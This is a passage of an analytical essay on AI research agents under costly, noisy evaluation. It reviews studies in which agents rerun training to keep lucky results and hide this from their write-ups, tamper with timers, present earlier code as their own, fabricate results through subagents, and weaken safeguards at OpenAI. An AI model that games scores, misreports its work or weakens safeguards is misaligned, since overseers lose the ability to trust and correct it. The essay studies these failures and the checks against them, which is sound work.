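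This conclusion fits the test better than machine learning research in general. Smith used one model, GLM-4.7, on one problem with a long published literature. The whole search ran on a two-core computer without a GPU, so each new attempt took few resources, and careful reasoning about the previous one could save little. Smith also imposed a fixed procedure on the model, while the best agents in the speedrun chose their own experiments.

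The paper still argues that hypotheses make search more efficient than evolution, although its own later experiments undercut this claim. It reports that its framework, Smith, needed about 2,100 calls to a language model, while FunSearch wrote 2 million programs to solve one instance of a mathematical problem. The ratio is nearly 1,000, but the calls are not comparable because each of Smith's was a working session with several steps. Smith used 229 million tokens in total, or 106,000 per call. FunSearch would have matched that total with 115 tokens per program, and it probably used more, since its prompts alone contained two earlier programs. At 500 to 1,000 tokens per program, it would have used four to nine times as many tokens as Smith. The reported costs are closer still, at $800 to $1,400 for FunSearch and a few hundred dollars for Smith.

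The number of scored programs matters more when scoring is expensive, and Smith's framework looks much better on that measure, with about 300 against FunSearch's 2 million. But FunSearch used an older model on a different problem, and part of its aim was to beat the best known mathematical results. On Smith's own problem, OpenEvolve needed only ten evaluations and no hypotheses to score 0.850 on the held-out datasets.

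### A search with runs of up to 19 hours

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's book recommendation team ran Karpathy's autoresearch loop on two systems for twelve weeks, with more than 220 experiments. An experiment took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU in the smaller system and 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs in the larger one, where it cost about 760 times as much.

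The larger system learns to place books so that those a customer is likely to buy next are close together. The team scored it by how often the next purchase was among a book's six nearest neighbours. The original loop lost 18% of its experiments to crashes, time limits and similar faults. The agent also repeated experiments that had already failed and kept making tiny changes to an approach that had stopped improving. Chandran and colleagues changed the loop in three ways.

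A second agent, the Code Fixer, now rewrites each training script before the script runs. On its first use, it corrected 14 faults, one of which would have made an eight-GPU job run on a single GPU for more than 10 hours. An earlier version only described the faults and left the first agent to repair them, which worked badly.

A third agent, the Criticizer, runs when the best score has improved by less than 8% over five experiments, and suggests a new direction in a few sentences. Its most useful suggestion was that the problem lay in the input data, not the model. The score then rose from 5.48% to 5.98% within three experiments.

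The third change was to store the notes on past experiments permanently, so that each new job starts with them. This helped only partly. In the smaller system, the agent tested 100 passes through the data at least six times, although it had been instructed not to try this again because it caused overfitting.

| Version of the loop | Best score |
|---|---|
| Hand-tuned system, after four engineer-weeks | 3.79% |
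| Agent changes settings and architecture only | 3.73% |
| Agent rewrites the training script | 4.17% |
| With the Code Fixer | 5.48% |
| With the Code Fixer and the Criticizer | 6.90% |

The final score of 6.90% is 1.82 times the hand-tuned one, but it was the best result from 11 evaluation dates. The average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the hand-tuned score. The team added the agents one after another, so later versions also benefited from earlier discoveries, and readers cannot tell from the table what each agent contributed. The scores come from past purchases, and tests with customers were still under way.

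The purchase data covered only about 17% of the catalogue, and the hand-tuned system ignored the other books. While working on something else, the agent noticed this gap in the data statistics and added a way to place the missing books using their text. Coverage rose 5.8-fold. Nobody had asked for this change and the score did not reward it, so a search that kept only higher-scoring changes would not have selected for it.

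The smaller system needed less supervision. Its script undid changes that failed, and a person updated the instructions between runs. Chandran and colleagues suggest checking experiments before running them when they are expensive and undoing failures when they are cheap, though they acknowledge that this advice is based on two systems.

*Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes another recommendation system in which each experiment takes days of training but only minutes of agent reasoning, so extra reasoning adds little to the total time. Lessons from failed runs go into a playbook that later experiments follow. The monitoring agents stopped after three to five hours, when their accumulated results no longer fitted into the language model's input, so they were replaced with short checks that each start afresh.

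Amazon's agents still do not fully plan experiments, because they choose what to try without weighing what a run might teach them against the compute it needs. The main agent once proposed a model that needed far more GPU memory than the existing one, without mentioning the extra compute. Chandran and colleagues list this kind of planning as an open problem.

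## How agents fail under the same cost and noise

An agent that plans its own experiments also decides how often to repeat a run and which result to report, so it can exploit noise as easily as guard against it. In Prime Intellect's study of the nanoGPT speedrun, agents had little to gain from one lucky run, because Prime Intellect accepted a record only after eight runs on seeds the agents could not change. Fable 5, the model that led that study, behaved worse in a test Epoch AI published in October 2026.

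### Matching a paper the agents had not seen

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) use a test called InnovationEval to measure whether an agent can discover a machine learning method as good as one from a recent human paper that the agent has never seen. The paper, by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method for post-training, the stage after a language model has learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning usually gives the model a single number for each attempt at a task, but many tasks also produce text explaining why an attempt failed, such as an error message. SDPO lets the model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

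Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, to try to beat a strong existing method without internet access. Each agent had to find ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

GPT-5.6 Sol beat the existing method, while Fable 5's method brought no gain. On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training significantly slower. When Owen and Bye counted only the parts of the method that fell within the task and compared scores at similar training times, the figure dropped to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to.

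Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the lucky results. According to their transcripts, both recognized that this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol left them out of its write-up.

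By the selection formula, the best score from 16 runs of a useless method is too high by an average of 1.77 standard deviations of the seed noise. Choosing among several checkpoints from each run increases this bias. A fixed search loop is also subject to this winner's curse, but its log records the number of runs, so anyone can estimate the bias. A reader of Sol's write-up would mistake the best of several runs for an ordinary result and could not correct for the selection.

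Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. They can't tell how far the agents were cheating intentionally, confused or just incoherent. Both agents also described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had built on.

By the time Owen and Bye finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. They tested two of these and also gave Fable 5 the paper's text.

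| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% at similar training time |
| Fable 5 | None | No gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from training | Highest score, from a partial copy of SDPO, but below SDPO itself |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably from training | Tried SDPO, gave it up, and scored below it |
| Fable 5 | Full text of the paper | Below SDPO |

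GPT-6 Astra did not credit SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO, an idea that works, after several negative experiments. It then presented a different change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to the score. Knowing the right idea was not enough for any of these agents, so carrying it out must be part of the difficulty.

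InnovationEval has covered only one paper so far, and its comparison is demanding for the agents because Hübotter and colleagues published SDPO after it had worked. Many human teams with the same assignment and 3,000 GPU-hours would probably fail too. The evidence about the reruns does not depend on that comparison.

### What $10,000 buys on the speedrun

In July 2026, METR estimated expenditure horizons on the nanoGPT speedrun, meaning the budgets up to which agents achieve more than people would with the same money. If *a*(*x*) is the percentage gain an agent makes with *x* dollars, and a person needs *c* dollars for each 1%, the horizon is the *x* at which

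*a*(*x*) = *x*/*c*

The definition assumes that agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so that the two curves cross.

METR based its value of $2,500 for *c* partly on interviews. Two contributors estimated that six of their records, worth 9.8% together, had taken about 140 hours. METR also had a language model estimate from the code how much effort each record took, and raised these estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. Combining the two sources gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

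METR then ran agents with six different models, starting from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100s at once and spend up to $10,000 over five days on GPU time and language model calls. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR told the agents to explore with few training runs and to use eight to confirm promising programs.

Afterwards, METR reran every program reported as an improvement at least 40 times. The scores shrank, and the gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their apparent gains were only noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8's final program was about 1.5% faster than the starting one, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster.

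Gains this small are easy to confuse with luck. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 variants, most of them permutations of a few settings. Based on djdumpling's measurements on this kind of speedrun, the luckiest of 650 variants with no real effect would look about 2.5% faster with one run each and about 0.9% faster with eight runs each. Even the smaller figure is almost as large as the model's real gain.

Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 implies a gain of 1.3% at that point. Spending the rest of its budget, up to $6,700, therefore added only about 0.2 points, whereas people would be expected to gain 2.7 points for the same money. The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's was worth adopting. The rest included brittle tricks, such as stopping as soon as the loss first reached the target, which can make one lucky measurement count as a result. The maintainer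 liked GPT-5.5's faster data-loading code but described most of the other changes as "fiddling with knobs".

The two human contributors had set 25 of the 82 records, and each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs in total. An agent that used its whole budget spent about twice that on experiments in five days. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." One record came from about 20 hours spent studying the validation text and the model's behaviour, followed by three to five hours of tuning on one GPU.

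METR cautions that its set-up gave agents constant access to 32 GPUs, which probably led them to run more experiments than they needed. A better set-up would lower the cost, though METR doubts that it would change the horizons or the largest gains much. METR also notes that the starting record already contained some improvements by AI agents, which may have left less for the tested agents to find.

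The human side is more uncertain. One contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over the year, which METR's figure leaves out. Spread over that person's 18 records, it comes to 28 hours each, more than the 24 hours that METR counted for an average record. The horizon depends heavily on this estimate:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
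|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The highest of these figures is an extrapolation because it exceeds what METR allowed an agent to spend. METR's findings from rerunning the programs do not depend on the cost of human labour.

Newer models are better at this kind of task. In an evaluation published in November, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance on a budget version of the speedrun. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

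### Agents that work on the timer

Timing is nearly exact when an engineer controls the conditions, but an agent may be able to change those conditions. The goal of the CIFAR-10 speedrun is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one GPU as quickly as possible. The record was 1.98 seconds when evaluators gave Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five attempts each, with 100 million tokens per attempt.

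Fable 5's best program took 1.828 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%. It trained on shrunken images first, then on full-size ones. People had long used this method on the larger ImageNet dataset, but not in the public CIFAR-10 records. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record, so the evaluators started them from an older program that took 2.59 seconds. From there, they mostly shortened the training schedule and tuned settings. Opus 4.8 considered shrinking the images, but it wrongly recalled that the older program's fastest versions already did this, and never tested the idea.

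The evaluators' timer had shown a 22% improvement for Fable 5. To find the true figure, the evaluators examined its changes one by one and timed the result 200 times, compared with 4 to 16 times during the search. All three models had tried to change what the timer measured instead of making the classifier train faster, and Fable 5 did so most often and most inventively. One of its tactics was to submit nearly the same program many times to try to get a faster machine. This is the same trick as rerunning training to get a lucky checkpoint, but here the noise comes from the hardware.

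In many cases, Fable 5 turned to these tactics only after it had reported that its legitimate work was finished and the script had prompted it to continue. It used "genuine" only for real speed-ups, which suggests that it could distinguish them from the rest, although it does not seem to have classed the rest as cheating. Its reports on its own work were also unreliable. In one attempt it found almost no real improvement, but its final report presented parts of the starting program as its own work.

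Noise also misled agents about their starting point. In an early version of the test, agents began with a recipe tuned to reach almost exactly 94%, so its first score sometimes fell just short. The agents then spent a lot of time trying to fix a recipe that wasn't broken. The evaluators lengthened its training schedule to prevent this. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 later got most of their measured gains by shortening the schedule again.

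### Research questions without a score

Many research questions have no single score that an agent could inflate. In what they call a shadow evaluation, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results like conference submissions. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a table of new data differs from the data a prediction model was trained on.

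Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 for the language model and a separate allowance of GPU time. The agents did all the engineering, including large literature reviews, repairs to crashed GPU machines and hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches.

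The agents dropped those ideas after weak experiments on small, hand-picked or synthetic data sets. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Both started with their most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection moved them to a less interesting one.

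An agent that treats "no significant gain" as "no gain" will discard many good ideas if it tests each one with only a few runs. Suppose an idea's true effect equals the standard deviation of the noise in one run. By the formula for the number of runs, a one-sided 5% test that compares one run with the idea to one run without it would miss the effect 83% of the time. With eight runs of each, the test would still miss it 36% of the time.

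Feedback did not help much. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of several outside AI reviewers, which exploits noise much as choosing the luckiest of several runs does. Their final reports cited that reviewer's recommendation to accept early drafts.

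Both agents managed their money badly, spending less than half of their language model budget. One declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the opposite mistake. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left when it started to test its best candidate at a larger scale.

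The agents did not invent or hide results, however. They started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. In five cases a subagent, a helper started by the main agent, made up or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it every time. The agents in InnovationEval, which had a score to raise, behaved quite differently. But two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues also note that the authors knew an AI system had written the papers, and that some of the team were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself explosively.

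In a larger test, nine agents worked on open scientific problems that have no reference answer. The researchers found integrity defects in 114 of the 135 resulting papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). Only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review, and no paper met all the scientists' criteria. The study itself, *Into the Unknown* (2026), warns that a paper can seem sound even though its experiments were never run as described.

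### Which checks a script can apply

Some of these failures also occur in a fixed search loop, while others occur only when an agent decides what to run and what to report.

| Failure | In a fixed search loop | In an agent that plans its experiments | Fixed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lucky results | Happens when many candidates compete | Can also rerun one candidate until it is lucky | Retrain the winner on seeds the agent cannot choose |
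| Hiding the number of attempts | Unlikely, since the script logs every run | Happens in write-ups | Log every run outside the agent's control |
| Exploiting the scoring code | Happens when a candidate hits on a loophole | Can look for loopholes on purpose | Keep the timer and scorer in files the agent cannot edit |
| Gaining by using more compute | Happens if the score ignores running time | Happens too | Compare at equal training time |
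| Dropping a good idea after a weak test | Happens to single candidates | Can end a whole line of research | Require a minimum number of runs before rejection |
| Spending too little or too much | Unlikely, since the script sets the number of runs | Happens in both directions | Reserve part of the budget for confirmation |

METR used several of these checks. After agents tried to cheat in early versions of the task, it moved the timer and the scoring code out of their reach. Its reruns also showed that some gains were only noise. At least one of Bespoke Labs' benchmarks for AI agents uses a hidden test set for its main score, so that agents can't tune their submissions to it.

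Agents can do well under such conditions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that make a language model less prone to deception, flattery and eight other faults. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one GPU, and public benchmarks supplied the scores. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, although each researcher had at most eight hours. The setting resembles the best case for program search, with short runs, a score that code can compute and effects large enough to hold up on new data.

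The compute needed to check a result depends on the length of a run. An eight-run test on the nanoGPT speedrun takes about 11 GPU-hours, at 1.4 GPU-hours per run, which is less than 1% of what Fable 5 used in its best attempt. If a budget covered only 20 full training runs, the same test would take 40% of it. Developers who can't spare that much compute have to accept a weaker test or rely more on what the agent reports.

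Retraining the winner also gives no information about the ideas an agent abandoned. Fable 5.1 never submitted a working version of SDPO, so no acceptance test could have shown that abandoning it was a mistake. A script could retest a random share of rejected ideas, as EvoAlloc does with the candidates it skips, but each retest takes as much compute as any other test.

The agent also must not be able to waive a check. Agents committed too early in Kirgis and colleagues' pilot runs, so the researchers barred them from writing the paper during the first 48 hours. But they let a subagent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient, and the agents still committed too early. A timer would have enforced the 48 hours, but it could not have made the agents run better experiments.

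## Whether costly and noisy evaluation makes agents necessary

Agents that plan their own experiments can save GPU-hours, but they also drop good ideas early and report lucky scores as ordinary ones. A developer who worries about this might prefer to do without them. Whether that is possible depends on an argument that people usually leave implicit:

1. Machine learning ideas rarely have scores that are both cheap and exact.
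2. An automated researcher can therefore run few experiments, so it has to choose each one well.
3. Choosing well depends on the results of earlier experiments.
4. A system that chooses its experiments from earlier results is an agent.
5. So automated AI research will use agents.

The first three steps mostly hold up. The trouble starts with the fourth.

### Few runs, chosen from earlier results

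The first step does not cover kernels and schedulers, which can be scored exactly with little compute. The step also matters little where runs are short and effects are large, as in the search for training methods that make a model less prone to deception.

The selection formula supports the argument that a search limited to few experiments should choose them carefully. With exact scores, a search that can test only 100 ideas instead of 1,000 makes up for the loss if its average proposal improves by 0.73 standard deviations. A language model can provide some of that improvement before the search produces any results, because it already knows a lot from its training about which ideas work.

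Using earlier results to choose later runs also helps, sometimes enormously. Suppose a team wants to find the highest learning rate at which a new optimizer still trains stably, to within a thousandth of the range it is considering. It could test 999 evenly spaced values at once. It could also test one value at a time, for ten rounds, each time trying the middle of the remaining range and discarding the half that the result rules out. A compromise is to test ten values per round, which cuts the range to an eleventh each time. The table assumes that each run takes 100 hours on one GPU at $2 an hour.

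| Plan | Runs | Rounds | Compute cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values at once | 999 | 1 | $199,800 | 4 days |
| Ten values per round | 30 | 3 | $6,000 | 12.5 days |
| Halve the range each time | 10 | 10 | $2,000 | 42 days |

Using earlier results cuts the cost a hundredfold, but the cheapest plan takes ten times as long. A laboratory in a hurry would probably choose the compromise between cost and time.

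Few research questions have such a clean boundary, and noise reduces the saving. Confirming a gain of 0.0005 on the nanoGPT speedrun takes 82 runs per recipe if the experimenter fixes the number in advance. A sequential test, a method from the 1940s, decides after every pair of runs whether to continue. If *D* is the amount by which the new recipe beat the old one in a pair, δ the gain the test looks for and σ the seed noise, the test adds

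δ(*D* − δ/2) / (2σ²)

to a running total. It accepts the new recipe when the total reaches 2.77 and rejects it when the total falls to −1.56. These limits give the same error rates as the fixed test. On average, the test needs about 51 pairs if the gain is real and 36 if there is none. That is a worthwhile saving, though nothing like a hundredfold.

### Gwern's case for agents

The best-known argument that such gains will lead to agents is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. The essay, most of which predates language model agents, starts from a distinction by Holden Karnofsky, who hoped developers would build advanced AI as tools. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the data. The tool displays the answer for a person to use, while the agent carries out the action. Google Maps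 is a tool because it ranks routes and the user does the driving.

Gwern expects agents to win for two reasons. They act faster, since no step has to wait for a person. They should also be more intelligent, because an algorithm learns better if it can choose what to compute and what to learn from. It might choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to work on a problem, which examples to train on, which settings and architectures to try, and what new data to collect. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. A robot arm that moved at random would almost never grip anything, so a recording of its movements would contain hardly any successes to learn from.

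For experiments, the argument rests on results from statistics. Sequential trials often stop after a fraction of the usual sample. Multi-armed bandits, which divide trials among several options according to the results so far, lose less during the trials than any fixed plan and also identify the best option more reliably. Queueing theory shows that even a little choice can help a lot. A customer who picks the shorter of two random queues has a much shorter worst-case wait than one who joins a queue at random, while a choice of three or more adds comparatively little.

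Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always limit itself to giving advice. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help, and a research agent with a hundred runs may not have enough. An agent that can rerun a candidate or abandon an idea has more ways to succeed than a script, but also more ways to go wrong, and it takes experiments to tell them apart. Gwern concedes that more flexible agents are harder to build and can need much more compute to train.

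The larger problem is that nearly all of this evidence concerns choice, and fixed rules make most of the choices. A sequential test needs two limits and a running total, and halving a range takes a few lines of code. In the essay, attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the words in its input, also counts as a choice. By that standard, even the model in FunSearch, which only wrote short functions, would be an agent. Critics have replied that letting an algorithm pick its own training examples is very far from full autonomy. That seems right, and the same is true of letting it pick the next training run.

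### Research divided among services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, agrees that automated research could speed up AI progress dramatically, but sees no need for an agent to run it. Developers would instead build many AI services that each perform bounded tasks, including the task of developing new services. Such a system could also make agents. Drexler thinks that even AI that improves AI requires no system with broad goals of its own, because optimizing an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. People could guide and monitor the work from outside the research loop without slowing it down.

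An expensive search for a training recipe could be divided fairly naturally among three services and a script. The services would propose changes, check the code and predict the results, while the script would allocate compute and retrain the best recipe on new seeds. Amazon's book recommendation team built something close to this when it added one agent to repair training scripts and another to suggest new directions.

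Some findings don't fit this division well. In the nanoGPT speedrun study, Kimi K3 deleted two parts of its own record recipe because a later change had made them useless. A service that tests only new proposals would never have retested them. A shared log and a rule for retesting old parts would cover this case, but a developer has to think of each such rule in advance.

A second difficulty was harder to see in 2019. One general-purpose language model can now fill most of these roles, so the services may differ only in their instructions and permissions. Dividing the work still limits what each copy can do, but if training has led the model to inflate results, the service that checks the work may inflate them too. Drexler lists many risks of the services approach, including that the services could help someone build dangerous agents, and calls for more study of how to keep agent-like behaviour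 from emerging.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would take no actions in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions using those theories. Both would express their uncertainty as probabilities. The system could help human scientists with their research, including the design of experiments, and check the proposed actions of AI agents.

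Experiment design needs no goal beyond a correct calculation, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company is considering a change to its next large model. The change has a 30% chance of helping, which would be worth $1 million, and otherwise it would cost the company $500,000. Adopting it untested would lose $50,000 on average, so the company would leave it out. Now suppose a small training run gives a good result 80% of the time if the change helps at full size and 20% of the time if it does not. If the company adopts the change only after a good result, its expected gain is

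0.3 × 0.8 × $1,000,000 − 0.7 × 0.2 × $500,000 = $170,000

and this is the most the run is worth. If the two rates were 60% and 40%, the run would be worth only $40,000. The same sum covers both noise and scale effects. A system that supplies the probabilities can rank every experiment on a list by its value minus its cost, and then stop.

Someone still has to put good experiments on the list. Kimi K3 found the fault in its SOAP code by devising and running a tiny test problem. A question-answering system might suggest such a test, but a person would have to ask, build the test, run it and return with the next question, which is slow if a search hits several such faults a day.

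Gwern also objects that systems that only give advice still affect the world. Google Maps changes traffic without controlling a car because drivers follow its directions. People who work with such systems also tend to lose the skill to correct them. In chess contests that paired people with programs, the programs eventually became so strong that human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, often decided games. If a laboratory ran every experiment such a system recommended, the system would effectively be an agent. The safety of the arrangement depends on how often the staff reject recommendations and whether they are right to do so.

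### Four meanings of "agent"

Much of this disagreement comes from a word that can mean at least four things:

- **Choosing the next experiment from results.** A bandit rule does this, and so does successive halving.
- **Acting over many steps.** The system writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, without a person in between.
- **Keeping a goal across projects.** When one search ends, the system selects the next one to serve the same aim.
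- **Caring about the outcome.** The system acts to bring about a result even when that means getting around a check or an instruction.

If "agent" means a system that chooses what to try next based on earlier results, then the need for adaptive choice does imply a need for agents. But this conclusion is mild, because AI research has used such systems for years. People who fear agents mostly have in mind systems that keep goals and protect them, and costly evaluation does not by itself make those necessary.

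| | High cost per run | Seed noise | Scale effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing from results | Needed, to save runs | Needed, to repeat close results | Needed, to move good ideas up in size |
| Acting over many steps | Useful, to fix faults before long runs | Rarely needed | Useful, to find out why a method breaks |
| Keeping a goal across projects | Not needed | Not needed | A record of past results is enough |
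| Caring about the outcome | Not needed | Harmful | Not needed |

Scripts already make most of the choices in the first row. The case for acting over many steps is stronger, because an agent that debugs its code on a small problem can avoid wasting a run that takes days. Acting over many steps is also necessary when a method fails in larger models. For example, no rule for dividing compute would have diagnosed Muon's problems in larger models. But such an investigation has an end, so a developer can give an agent one question, a budget and a deadline, then shut it down when it returns an answer.

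The measured benefit of agents is modest so far. In AIRA2, agents clearly beat single prompts in the first hours but barely did after three days. However, these tests used Kaggle competitions, where a failed attempt wastes hours at most.

Scale effects come closest to requiring something that lasts beyond one project. Estimating *r*, the correlation between ideas' effects in small runs and their effects at target scale, requires ideas tested at both scales. Distinguishing an *r* of 0.7 from one of 0.3, with the same error rates as before, takes about 23 such ideas. Few projects could run that many at target scale, so the evidence has to accumulate over years. A database can store it, and any later system can read it, whether or not that system shares the goals of the one that recorded it.

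Caring about the outcome does harm when scores are noisy, because it gives an experimenter a reason to rerun a recipe until it gets a lucky score, as both agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval did. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no score to raise and did not hide their results, so an agent's honesty may depend partly on whether it has a score to raise.

The four meanings may be harder to separate in practice than in theory. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers cannot simply choose to build a docile tool. It claims that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and that harder problems will strengthen this effect. If that is right, a company that trains a model to persist through days of failed experiments may also be training it to keep going when a safeguard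 should stop it.

Recent incidents give this some support. According to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In October the company reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Neither incident required a goal that lasted across projects, but they show that acting over many steps carries its own risks, so an agent with a deadline and one question still needs limits on what it can access.

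### What competition favours

A developer could accept all these distinctions and still expect agents to take over. Gwern argues that if compute is the main limit on progress, competition favours whoever gets the most out of each GPU-hour, whether or not agents are strictly necessary. Drexler thinks that competition gives developers little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, and that human oversight adds value to design work.

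Both could be right at different prices. Suppose judgement about which experiments to run lets a search reach the same result with a fraction *g* fewer runs. If a run costs *c* and the judgement costs *a* per run, the search saves money as long as

*a* < *c* × *g* / (1 − *g*)

The table takes *g* as 20%, which is a guess, and $2 per GPU-hour.

| One run | Compute cost | Most that judgement can cost per run |
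|---|---|---|
| Five minutes on one GPU | $0.17 | $0.04 |
| Speedrun run of 1.4 GPU-hours | $2.80 | $0.70 |
| Three hours on eight GPUs | $48 | $12 |
| 100 hours on one GPU | $200 | $50 |
| 100 hours on 1,000 GPUs | $200,000 | $50,000 |

Fifteen minutes of a researcher's time costs $37.50 at the $150 an hour METR used, which is worth spending only on runs of about 75 GPU-hours or more. For five-minute runs, only a script or a very brief model call is worth its cost. Agents have the clearest advantage on runs between these sizes, where a few dollars of reasoning per run is worthwhile but a person's time is still too expensive.

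For the largest runs, a human decision costs very little compared with the run, so saving money is a weak reason to remove people, and so is saving time. Gwern notes that if people account for half the delay in a process, automating everything else can at most double its speed. By the same reasoning, if someone takes an hour to approve each 100-hour run, removing that person saves about 1% of the time. Avoiding idle chips is a better reason. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs that waits ten hours overnight for a decision wastes $20,000, although a queue of approved experiments would avoid most of that.

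So the pressure to use agents is strongest for the many medium-sized experiments that come before a large run. These experiments are still a great deal of research, and whoever plans them has a lot of influence over which ideas get a large run.

In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers that the company published in November, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents. If this answer is taken literally, a team with agents and 70 GPUs does as well as one with 100 GPUs and no agents, so agents make each GPU about 1.4 times as useful. But the choice was hypothetical, and the respondents were thinking of all the help they get from agents, much of which is coding rather than planning experiments.

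The agents also use compute. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day, as much as renting 50 H100s around the clock. Serving the model costs OpenAI less than its list price, but the agents still have to save many experiments to cover their cost.

Rules that restrict agents would not leave their chips idle. In August, OpenAI tightened security around its strongest model, Astra, and the reinforcement learning compute for models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. OpenAI reported in September that increased compute for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A company that stopped using agents to plan research would presumably give the GPUs to fixed search loops or to its human researchers. It would lose the difference in quality between agents and these alternatives, which, based on AIRA2, could be small for some tasks.

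### What laboratories do now

OpenAI has published unusually detailed measurements of its own use of agents. By September 2026 it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, chose which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system.

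OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research work, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. That share probably understates the agents' influence, because a decision to drop an idea takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment takes thousands of words. An agent can also end a line of research by reporting a run as a failure, even if none of its output is counted as planning.

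The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out on 18 November. It estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
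| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which could explain part of the rise. The estimates are also OpenAI's own and depend on its judgement of what counts as success.

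The last two rows are the opposite of what the cost of scoring would suggest, since program search does best on code that runs models, while monitoring happens inside expensive training runs. But a program search makes thousands of attempts at one small piece of code, while an agent with a serving task may have to fit a larger change into a complicated system without help. Watching a run for problems is a narrower job. If that explains the gap, a laboratory would do well to give a fixed search loop the parts of its serving code that it can isolate and test.

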